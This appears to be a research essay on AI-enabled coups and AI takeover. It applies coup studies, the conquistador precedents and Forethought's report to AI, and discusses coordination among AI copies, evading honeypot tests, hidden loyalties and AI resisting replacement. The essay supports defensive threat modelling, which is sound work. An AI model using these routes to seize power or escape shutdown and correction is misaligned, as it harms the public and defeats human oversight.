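For human plotters, the three columns are almost the same. At ten standard deviations, the straight-line estimate is twice the true chance if the returns to skill level off, and less than a quarter of the true chance if there is a threshold. More data on humans would not help, because the last two columns are identical throughout the human range.

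There are some reasons to expect the advantage from greater ability to level off. The study of monarchs found clear harm from the least able rulers but much less evidence that brilliant ones outdid competent ones. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, told Patel that talking about an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Horsepower grew enormously, but it was only one of many things that changed. *The Power of Intelligence* questions the common assumption that a superintelligence would have almost unlimited power, since even a perfect reasoner would have to obey the laws of physics.

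A threshold is plausible too, because *c* now consists largely of other people's willingness to help. An AI that could replace those people with machines would no longer face the same limit. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, finds that the most radical ways for humans to lose power require extremely powerful AI, and regards the case for expecting such AI as speculative. But an AI might also reach the threshold without becoming more capable, because a government could raise *c* by giving its soldiers' and officials' jobs to AI.

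### Numbers without genius

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2022) argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Developing such a system takes far more computing than running a copy of it. If developing it took enough computing to run one copy for 300 million years, the same amount could run 300 million copies for a year.

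Karnofsky himself estimates that there would be several hundred million copies of the AI. That would be more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and perhaps 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

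Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the copies want to overthrow humanity and will work together to do it. His argument depends more on that assumption than on the number of copies, because subjects have always greatly outnumbered their rulers but rarely manage to act together. His reply to people who expect clear warning signs also depends on coordination. He says a population can look peaceful until its members see a chance to act together, as often happens before civil wars and revolutions.

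Copies of one AI might coordinate much more easily than people do. Two colonels each have to guess what the other will do, but two identical systems with the same information will tend to reach the same decision, and each can predict this. Copies with different jobs would have different information, though, and might have different aims. They could be rivals if each wanted its own user's project to succeed.

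In Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an AI chief executive replaces a company's middle managers with copies of itself and learns from what each of them sees. Employees would no longer pursue their own interests at the company's expense. Patel was only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. He also expected that the AI managers would know everything about the firm while its shareholders knew almost nothing, which would be a new problem.

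So Patel's preference for firms over a lone genius is not very reassuring. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes a gradual route to AI control, in which AI systems accumulate power and resources because they can get them more easily than humans can. Successful firms run by AI systems could take this route legally, and those systems could already hold a strong position by the time anyone tried to seize power.

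Copying would also make a plot easier to keep secret. In the earlier example, a plot with 200 recruits, each with a 1% chance of giving it away, had a 9% chance of success. If copies of a loyal AI did the work of 190 of them, only ten people would need to know, and the chance of success would rise to 60%, the same as the general's. Copies could therefore give a plotter one of the main advantages of high rank, which is needing few recruits.

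Copies of an AI share the same character, so they would probably either all be willing to betray a plot or all be unwilling, and adding more would not multiply the risk of a traitor. But each copy leaves traces of what it does. If every copy had an independent 1% chance of attracting an investigator's attention, 200 copies would be no safer than 200 human recruits who each carried the same risk. An investigator who recognised one copy's behaviour could then look for the same pattern in the others.

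AI plotters would have another disadvantage. Developers can test an AI in a way that nobody could test a colonel, by offering it the same chance to commit treason a thousand times, wiping its memory each time, and counting how often it accepts. A capable AI may recognise the test, though. Copies of an AI would also share the same mistakes. When Lenin proposed an armed rising, two members of the Central Committee voted against him, but a committee of copies might contain nobody inclined to object to a bad plan.

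### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

The conquistadors are the favourite historical example of a few outsiders overpowering a much larger society. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues that their conquests make it less implausible that a small AI could take over the world in mildly favourable circumstances. He says the conquistadors had a tiny share of the world's resources, only moderately better technology and strategy, and little knowledge of the places they attacked, and that they also fought one another.

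Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlán, and ruled through him until the inhabitants rebelled. The Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses, but Cortés came back in 1521 and captured the city. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and seized its emperor in an ambush. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, captured major ports around the Indian Ocean.

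The small number of Spaniards is misleading because most of the people who defeated the Aztecs were the Aztecs' neighbours. Kokotajlo puts Cortés's army for the final assault on Tenochtitlán at about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of it. Some of the allies had resented Aztec rule for years, while Tlaxcala, the most important ally, had never come under it.

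Technology helped in all three cases, but Kokotajlo doubts that it was enough, partly because some of Albuquerque's enemies had more cannons than he did. He also doubts that 500 local warriors with Spanish weapons and training would have conquered Mexico. He concludes, as a "non-expert guess", that the missing factor was cunning in strategy and diplomacy.

This is an argument by elimination, so it works only if Kokotajlo has ruled out everything else. He thinks the commanders' advantage came from experience rather than exceptional individual talent, since one small region was unlikely to produce so many brilliant commanders at once. Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for generations. Skill of that kind belongs to a group, as Patel would expect. An AI might also pick it up by reading, although a written account of a conquest may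 not be much use without practice.

Disease is the obvious alternative explanation for these conquests. Smallpox killed many people on all sides in Mexico. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, whose sons then fought a civil war that ended just before Pizarro reached the winner. After readers raised this point, Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might happen only in times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew the caveat after reading three long books on the subject.

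Kokotajlo was probably right that plague isn't essential, since it played no part in Albuquerque's success. But all three men relied on local allies, and he calls them crucial to Albuquerque. So some division among the people under attack looks necessary. That condition is fairly easy to meet, because most states have rivals abroad and discontented groups at home.

Kokotajlo also says that the conquistadors had few failures to set against their successes, but there were more than he allows. Albuquerque failed to capture Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea trade outside Portuguese control. Hernando de Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, so he had as much relevant experience as almost anyone alive. In 1539 he landed in Florida with about 600 men, more than Cortés or Pizarro had started with. He spent three years marching through what is now the south-eastern United States and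 died there without conquering any of it.

De Soto's technology and experience were at least as good as before, but he found many separate chiefdoms and no emperor whose capture would bring millions of people under his control. In Mexico and Peru, the Spaniards took over systems of obedience that other people had built, much as coup plotters do when they capture a president.

The conquests are therefore good evidence that a small group with an unfamiliar advantage can win when its targets are divided and used to obeying a central authority. They are weaker evidence for the importance of skill, since skill, weapons and local allies were all present each time. They provide very little evidence about intelligence, because nobody has shown that the conquistadors were cleverer than the people they conquered.

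An AI could also find human allies who underestimated it. One important difference is that people build AI systems, study them and own the computers they run on. The Aztecs could not inspect Cortés before he arrived, and they could not stop more Spaniards from coming because Spain was far beyond their reach.

### Which findings survive?

The finding that soldiers obey the side they expect to win should apply almost unchanged to a coup planned by an AI, because the soldiers would have the same reasons to avoid a losing side. An AI might be better than human plotters at making victory look certain, but it would still fail against a presidential guard that expected to lose everything under the new regime.

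Position should also give an AI an advantage, though in different forms. An AI can't be a general with thirty years of friendships in the army, and few officers would openly accept its authority. However, it could have access to orders, accounts and communications, or work for someone who holds high office.

The estimates of how much ability matters don't apply to highly capable AI, because they come from a range of ability where an effect that levels off looks the same as one with a threshold. The success rate of about half doesn't apply either, since it may only reflect what human plotters stand to gain and lose. An AI with nine times as much to gain as to lose would act at a 10% chance of success. One that expected its developers to replace it next month might accept even worse odds, as officers facing dismissal apparently did in Turkey in 2016.

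Research on armed groups that lose their leaders also applies poorly to AI, because an exact copy of an AI would be as able as the original. Shutting down one copy would achieve little if others were running elsewhere.

The evidence on restraints is the hardest to judge. Parliaments seem to have made a monarch's ability matter less because ministers, tax collectors and soldiers respected parliament's authority. A court or legislature could restrain an AI in the same way as long as people who respected its authority carried out its orders. If AI systems did that work instead, the orders would restrain the AI only if those systems followed them, and evidence about human officials cannot show whether they would.

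## What do the findings change in threat models of AI inside institutions?

A threat model should cover how capable an AI is, what it has authority to do, and who could still stop a seizure of power by refusing to cooperate. An AI that took over the work of soldiers and officials could make a seizure much easier even if it planned no better than an average politician. A far cleverer AI without access to anything important would face most of the obstacles that have stopped human outsiders.

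### What AI had access to in late 2026

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), writes that companies now give AI models their most sensitive data and let them take "mission-critical actions". He proposes treating every advanced model as an insider risk, as companies already treat powerful employees. His reason is that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control, even if it isn't malicious. He argues that companies should therefore "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", using controls outside the model to limit what it can see and do.

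A similar distinction between skill and position applies to AI models inside institutions. A model's developer supplies its skill, but the organisation that uses it decides its position. Two copies of the same model have very different positions if one only drafts letters and the other can move money.

Governments use these models too. In *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, Forethought, an organisation that researches the effects of advanced AI, cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude played a part in the American raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and helped with targeting in the conflict with Iran. A recent executive order also gives parts of the American government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

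In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) describes more ambitious plans. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, would take over half of federal government operations within two years. A Russian minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. These statements of intent don't show how much authority AI will get.

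Armed forces have automated much less. Jake Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, writes that he once commanded a company in the U.S. military with about $400 million of attack helicopters, drones and other equipment. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. People still launch the military's "AI-enabled" drones and mostly fly them. In late 2026, then, AI had wide access to information and office work but little direct control of force.

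### The Forethought report

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed account of how a small group could use AI to seize power. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Davidson and his colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. They identify three things that would make a coup easier, even in an established democracy.

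One threat is that a leader could replace the people who carry out his orders with AI systems that obey only him. Even dictators have always needed many such people, and some refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect strong pressure to make these systems follow the law, but give several reasons it might fail. Leaders have real authority and an obvious interest in obedient machines. It is hard to specify what an AI should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. A war could also cut testing short. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an army trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority.

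Another is hidden loyalty, in which an AI appears to serve an institution but works for somebody else. The head of an AI company who had replaced most of the staff with obedient AI systems could order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which could pass it on to later ones until some of them reached the government or the army. Researchers have already built simple models that hide their aims, but Forethought judged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to build a hidden loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing.

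The last is exclusive access to strong capabilities. Different groups could keep one another in check if they all had equally good AI, but very few organisations can afford to develop the strongest models, and their leaders could keep the best capabilities for themselves. Their opponents might not know what those capabilities were.

These dangers reinforce one another. A company head could use openly obedient systems to create secretly loyal ones, and a president with exclusive access could ask for advice on getting loyal systems into the army. Secretly loyal systems could also help their master while giving everyone else poor advice.

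In this report's terms, exclusive access mainly adds skill. Hidden loyalty gives somebody a position that nobody else knows about. An openly loyal workforce changes structural conditions, because it removes people who could have refused. The table applies the same distinctions to four cases that threat models often treat as one.

| Case | Source of position | Who must still cooperate | What extra skill adds |
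|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises a leader in office | The leader's office | Soldiers, officials and political allies | Better timing and fewer mistakes |
| AI replaces staff and soldiers | The leader's office and control of the AI | Engineers, suppliers and remaining staff | Little, once the machines obey |
| AI with delegated authority acts for its own goals | Access that people have given it | People who could withdraw that access | Better concealment and timing |
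| Capable AI has no office or access | None | Almost everyone | A chance of winning a position |

### An adviser to a leader in office

A president who consults an AI still needs the same soldiers, officials and allies, so the AI can help only with planning and persuasion. More than four in five self-coups by elected leaders have succeeded without AI, so better advice could raise the success rate by less than 20 percentage points. It could make a larger difference by encouraging more attempts, since skilled plotters can challenge more secure governments than less skilled plotters would.

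Good advice might also prevent an attempt. Before President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea in 2024, a competent and honest adviser would have pointed out that neither the public nor his own party supported him.

Some writers on AI safety argued in 2026 that high executive office is the easiest route to permanent power through AI. An American president or a Chinese general secretary already commands the security services. In an emergency, officials tend to follow legally doubtful orders, and courts may take months to rule on them. It would be enough for most officials not to resist. On this argument, a company or a rogue AI that wanted power would do better to win over such a leader than to build its own army, which would be slow and conspicuous.

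The evidence on coups and self-coups supports this, because position has been a large advantage. The rarity of military coups in rich democracies is only partly reassuring, since leaders such as Viktor Orbán weakened democratic checks by mostly legal means. But office has often not been enough. Jorge Serrano of Guatemala lost power about a week after he closed Congress, and democracy survived most of the populist governments that Weyland studied. The argument is strongest where the leader is very popular, or where AI has already replaced the people who might refuse.

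Davidson is unsure how far better advice alone could take a leader. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he said it was "a lot less clear" that exclusive access would be enough without loyal AI in the army or government. The most obvious use for the advice would be to get loyal AI adopted there. He also expected AI to become good at political strategy later than at coding or mathematics, because it is much harder to give a model feedback in training on whether a political plan worked.

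### Who can use the strongest models?

A capability helps a plotter most when his opponents don't have it. In 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit software weaknesses on its own, was too dangerous for public release. It limited access to its own staff, a few customers and the members of Project Glasswing. Members such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase could use the model to repair important software before other developers had anything similar.

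Repairing software first makes it harder for a small group to disrupt a country at a critical moment. But one company decided which organisations could protect themselves this way, without any public rules for choosing them. Forethought had similarly recommended giving powerful hacking capabilities first to the people who secure critical systems. It also recommended that several independent parties monitor how those people use them.

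Governments can also control access to AI models. Gunitsky describes a June 2026 US export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Restricting a dangerous model reduces misuse but gives power to whoever controls access. Releasing it to everyone removes that power but may help terrorists and hostile states. For the most dangerous capabilities, Forethought suggests giving access to several bodies that watch one another. These might include auditors, legislators and more than one part of the executive.

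### When nobody is left to refuse

In Seoul in December 2024, some commanders refused President Yoon's orders. Forethought's policy article says their refusal probably prevented something worse. A president would not face such refusals if AI systems did the commanders' work and simply followed his instructions.

Suppose an illegal order has to pass through ten officers, each with an independent 70% chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is 0.7^10, or about 3%. Now suppose the leader replaces some of the officers with machines that always obey. In this example, the plotters must also do their own part well, which weaker plotters manage 40% of the time and stronger ones 80%.

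| Officers still human | Chance that all of them obey | Weaker plotters succeed | Stronger plotters succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 5 | 17% | 7% | 13% |
| 2 | 49% | 20% | 39% |
| 0 | 100% | 40% | 80% |

Replacing all ten officers makes success about 35 times as likely for both groups without making either better at planning, so the change is structural. Weaker plotters who need only two officers are almost nine times as likely to succeed as stronger plotters who need ten. Real refusals aren't independent, because officers watch what their colleagues do, but removing people who might refuse would still help the plotters.

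Planning might also become easier. Davidson told AXRP that a head of state whose military robots were all loyal to him would not need brilliant advice, because the strategy would be "quite obvious". If so, even weak plotters would usually do their part well, and both figures in the last row would be close to 100%.

Automation would change the coordination game as well. A plotter has to make victory look certain to human officers, but he would not need to do this with machines if he controlled their training, because a machine's response depends on how it was trained. In Davidson's example, 10% of a force's systems are secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% do nothing during a constitutional crisis. The loyal 10% could be enough for him to seize power, so training machines to stay neutral is not a safe default.

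AI could also reduce a leader's dependence on people outside the army. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that AI greatly cuts the cost and labour of mass surveillance. A leader could then use a smaller secret police, with fewer members who might leak its plans or warn its targets.

Gunitsky doubts that AI can free rulers from depending on people. The most capable generals are also the best placed to launch a coup, so dictators often prefer loyal but mediocre people and govern badly as a result. AI might offer them competence without the risk of a coup. But engineers have to maintain the machines, and a ruler can't judge their work, so they could delay a warning or change what he sees on his screen. Most autocracies would also have to rent their AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle, for example, will operate the Emirates' largest AI data centre, which leaves the country partly dependent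 on decisions in Washington.

Officials may resist AI that is meant to control them. China's Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

Gunitsky gives good reasons to think a ruler would still need other people's help. This offers everyone else only limited reassurance, because a ruler can watch, pay or threaten a few hundred engineers much more easily than an army and civil service. In the table, cutting the number of officers who must cooperate from ten to two makes success about 17 times as likely, although either of the two could still refuse. The engineers might also take power themselves.

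Replacing people with AI could take a long time. Steckler points out that some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s and that the US nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. Forethought expects military competition and AI-run research to speed this up, and notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. Office work could also change sooner than armies because it needs little new equipment, so a leader who controlled prosecutors and the election commission could do a lot of damage before he had any robot soldiers.

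### An AI company without an army

The head of an AI company would have exclusive access to its models from the start, but no right to command the state's forces. Davidson told AXRP that this makes a company coup harder in one important way, because the company would have to hide its systems' loyalty, while a president can openly demand that military AI obey the commander-in-chief. Somebody might discover the hidden loyalty years later with a better test. An army would also use hundreds of different AI systems, and the company might not be able to control them all.

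Arms manufacturers already supply weapons without launching coups. Davidson suggests this is partly because soldiers have to operate the weapons and partly because several competing firms make them. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and one company with a large lead in AI might design most of the weapons.

His interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that fear of its own AI might hold a company back. If a company could train a model to deceive everyone else, it would have reason to worry that the model was deceiving the company too. Davidson was not convinced, because the company might have much better tests than outsiders. But he agreed that a plotter would probably want to spread the model through the army faster than competitors could, and that a company afraid of losing control of it might hesitate.

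### AI with aims of its own

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) compares an AI-enabled coup with an AI takeover and finds the two threat models very similar. In both, superhuman AI seizes power, and only the beneficiary differs. This short comparison is useful but leaves out how the AI gets its position, which the evidence from human attempts suggests is one of the most important steps.

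An AI acting for its own goals would start with the access people had given it. Unlike a president, it would have no recognised right to be obeyed. Officials might follow instructions it passed on, but only while they believed a person with authority had approved them. Anyone who could check with that person or withdraw the AI's access could still stop it.

An AI's access may become harder to withdraw over time, much as Svolik's dictators become harder to remove. Suppose an AI with hostile aims would eventually do 100 units of damage to the company that uses it. At first, switching it off costs 10 units, because the staff can still do its work. The company should switch it off if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the AI is hostile. After most of the staff have left, switching it off costs 60 units, so the company should do it only if it thinks that chance is above 60%. If the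 cost rises above 100, the company will keep the AI running even if it is certain the AI is hostile. The company can become this dependent without the AI deceiving anyone, because each task it hands over saves it money.

Steckler argues that a military takeover by AI is improbable because several unlikely things would all have to happen. The AI would have to want power and be able to defeat or deter armies, and people would have to be careless enough to give it the opportunity. If three conditions were independent and each had a 30% chance, all three would hold less than 3% of the time.

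But the conditions may have a common cause. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a frantic AI race, and each condition is 80% likely with a race and about 13% likely without one. Each condition still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance of all three is now about 13%. Steckler's case therefore depends on the number of obstacles and on how far the same pressures would produce both dangerous AI and careless governments.

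### A capable AI with no office or access

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the Chilean coup of September 1973 as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover. It suggests that an autonomous AI with harmful aims could conceivably organise something similar remotely.

Chile's 1973 coup is a poor precedent for an outsider seizing power, because the commanders of the armed forces led it. That June, a lieutenant colonel had sent tanks against the presidential palace, and loyal troops defeated him within hours. Rank doesn't fully explain why the commanders succeeded in September, because by then the crisis had deepened and the loyal commander of the army had resigned. But an AI with no access would have had even less power than the colonel, who commanded a regiment.

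An AI that starts without money, allies or access would first have to get some. The persuasion experiments suggest that it could change many people's opinions, but they didn't test whether it could get an official to break the law. Skill matters a lot for this AI because it has nothing else to rely on, though even a large relative improvement in its chances may leave them low.

The main exception is an AI capable enough to do without human help. Davidson told AXRP that a superintelligent AI might quickly produce decisive weapons in automated factories, but only if one accepts what he called the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about its abilities. It would still need those factories, so its power would depend on who built them and who could shut them down.

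### What to measure

Developers still need to test what their models can do, such as finding weaknesses in software, because a large enough increase in ability could remove the need for human help. But the same model can be harmless in one position and dangerous in another, so an assessment has to cover the institution too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that concentrated control of AI does not by itself show that a catastrophe would follow, and that a threat model has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

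The four cases suggest some questions for an assessment:

1. Which actions can the AI take without a person's approval?
2. Whose refusal would stop an illegal order today, and which of those people does the institution plan to replace?
3. How long would it take the institution to work without the AI, and what would that cost?
4. How many of the bodies that are supposed to check one another use the same model?
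5. How much better is the AI available to leaders than the AI available to legislators, judges and auditors?

A person may have the right to refuse but no real chance to do so. An official who spends one minute on each AI decision needs almost seven hours to review 400 a day. If the system makes 4,000, he can review only one in ten. People also tend to defer to machines, a tendency called automation bias. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that this bias replaces military commanders' judgement with deference. An institution could test its reviewers by including some clearly unlawful orders in an exercise. If they approve 95 out of 100, their power to refuse is mostly formal.

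Outsiders may struggle to answer these questions. Forethought's policy article says that government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data, so the companies can't see how officials use their models, and that legislatures often lack access and technical staff. It recommends that governments log all their use of AI and treat the logs as official records. Auditors would then have a full record of what each participant did, which they rarely have with human conspirators.

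### Old protections with new weak points

Rulers and constitutions have long divided command of the armed forces. Forethought recommends two ways to divide command of military AI. Junior officers could each command a small group of machines, so that a general could use a large force only through human subordinates. Or a large force could obey only orders that several people had approved.

Dividing AI systems into rival bodies may prevent coups less well than dividing soldiers does. De Bruin found that rival forces often resist a coup because they fear what the new regime would do to them. An AI system has no career to lose, so its developers would have to train it to resist. Rival bodies that use the same model might also share its flaws.

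Suppose a country has five automated forces, and each model has a 5% chance of a hidden loyalty or weakness that gives a plotter control of any force using it.

| Forces under a plotter's control | All five use one model | Five independent models |
|---|---|---|
| At least three | 5% | 0.1% |
| At least one | 5% | 23% |

Using several suppliers is a strong protection if a plotter needs most of the forces, but it is worse than using one if a single force can win while the others stand aside. Dividing command therefore requires clear rules about when the remaining forces should resist. The suppliers also have to be independent. Forethought warns that if several weapons makers design their systems with the same company's AI, that company might still be able to compromise all those systems.

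Nadella gives companies similar advice. He wants no important outcome to depend on a single model, and no model to check its own work. Models can test one another, but he warns that this may produce "nested black boxes", in which one model that nobody understands watches another. So he also wants human-readable records, controls outside the model and an emergency brake that lets an authorised person stop it mid-task. The brake helps less if the authorised person is the one misusing the model, so somebody else also needs the power to use it.

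Independent channels of information have helped to defeat coups before, as President Erdoğan's mobile phone did in Turkey in 2016. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, officers lose that protection because most of them rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters gain control of the adviser and use it to tell them all that the army supports the coup. Private messages normally do little to create common knowledge, but if every officer knows that his colleagues consult the same adviser, each can infer what the others have heard, so the private answers create common knowledge as a broadcast would. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call this reliance on shared models algorithmic monoculture and warn that it reduces the variety of thinking that lets people notice what the models miss. Officers would be safer if they could reach colleagues and civilian leaders without going through the adviser.

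Legal limits are the hardest protection to carry over to institutions that use AI. Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, but somebody has to interpret the law in a crisis. If every military AI obeyed a supreme court without question, the judges could stage a coup. That is not a serious danger today because soldiers and officials would probably ignore a court that declared itself the government. People's ability to refuse orders limits courts as well as presidents, and an AI that always obeyed one legal authority would remove that limit.

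Leaders can also take protections away, as Charles I did when he dissolved Parliament. Forethought accepts this but argues that some protections are harder to remove, such as the terms on which a company supplies its AI, because a government can't change those alone. A 2026 dispute tested that idea when Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the government refused any restrictions, and in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic could still keep its terms, but the government could make that expensive and look for another supplier.

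Even protections that a determined leader could remove may be useful. Forethought suggests that many people would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. In the models of when plotters act, obstacles can likewise make coups rarer without making the remaining attempts less successful. A government that judged its safeguards only by how many attempts they defeated could therefore miss most of their benefit.
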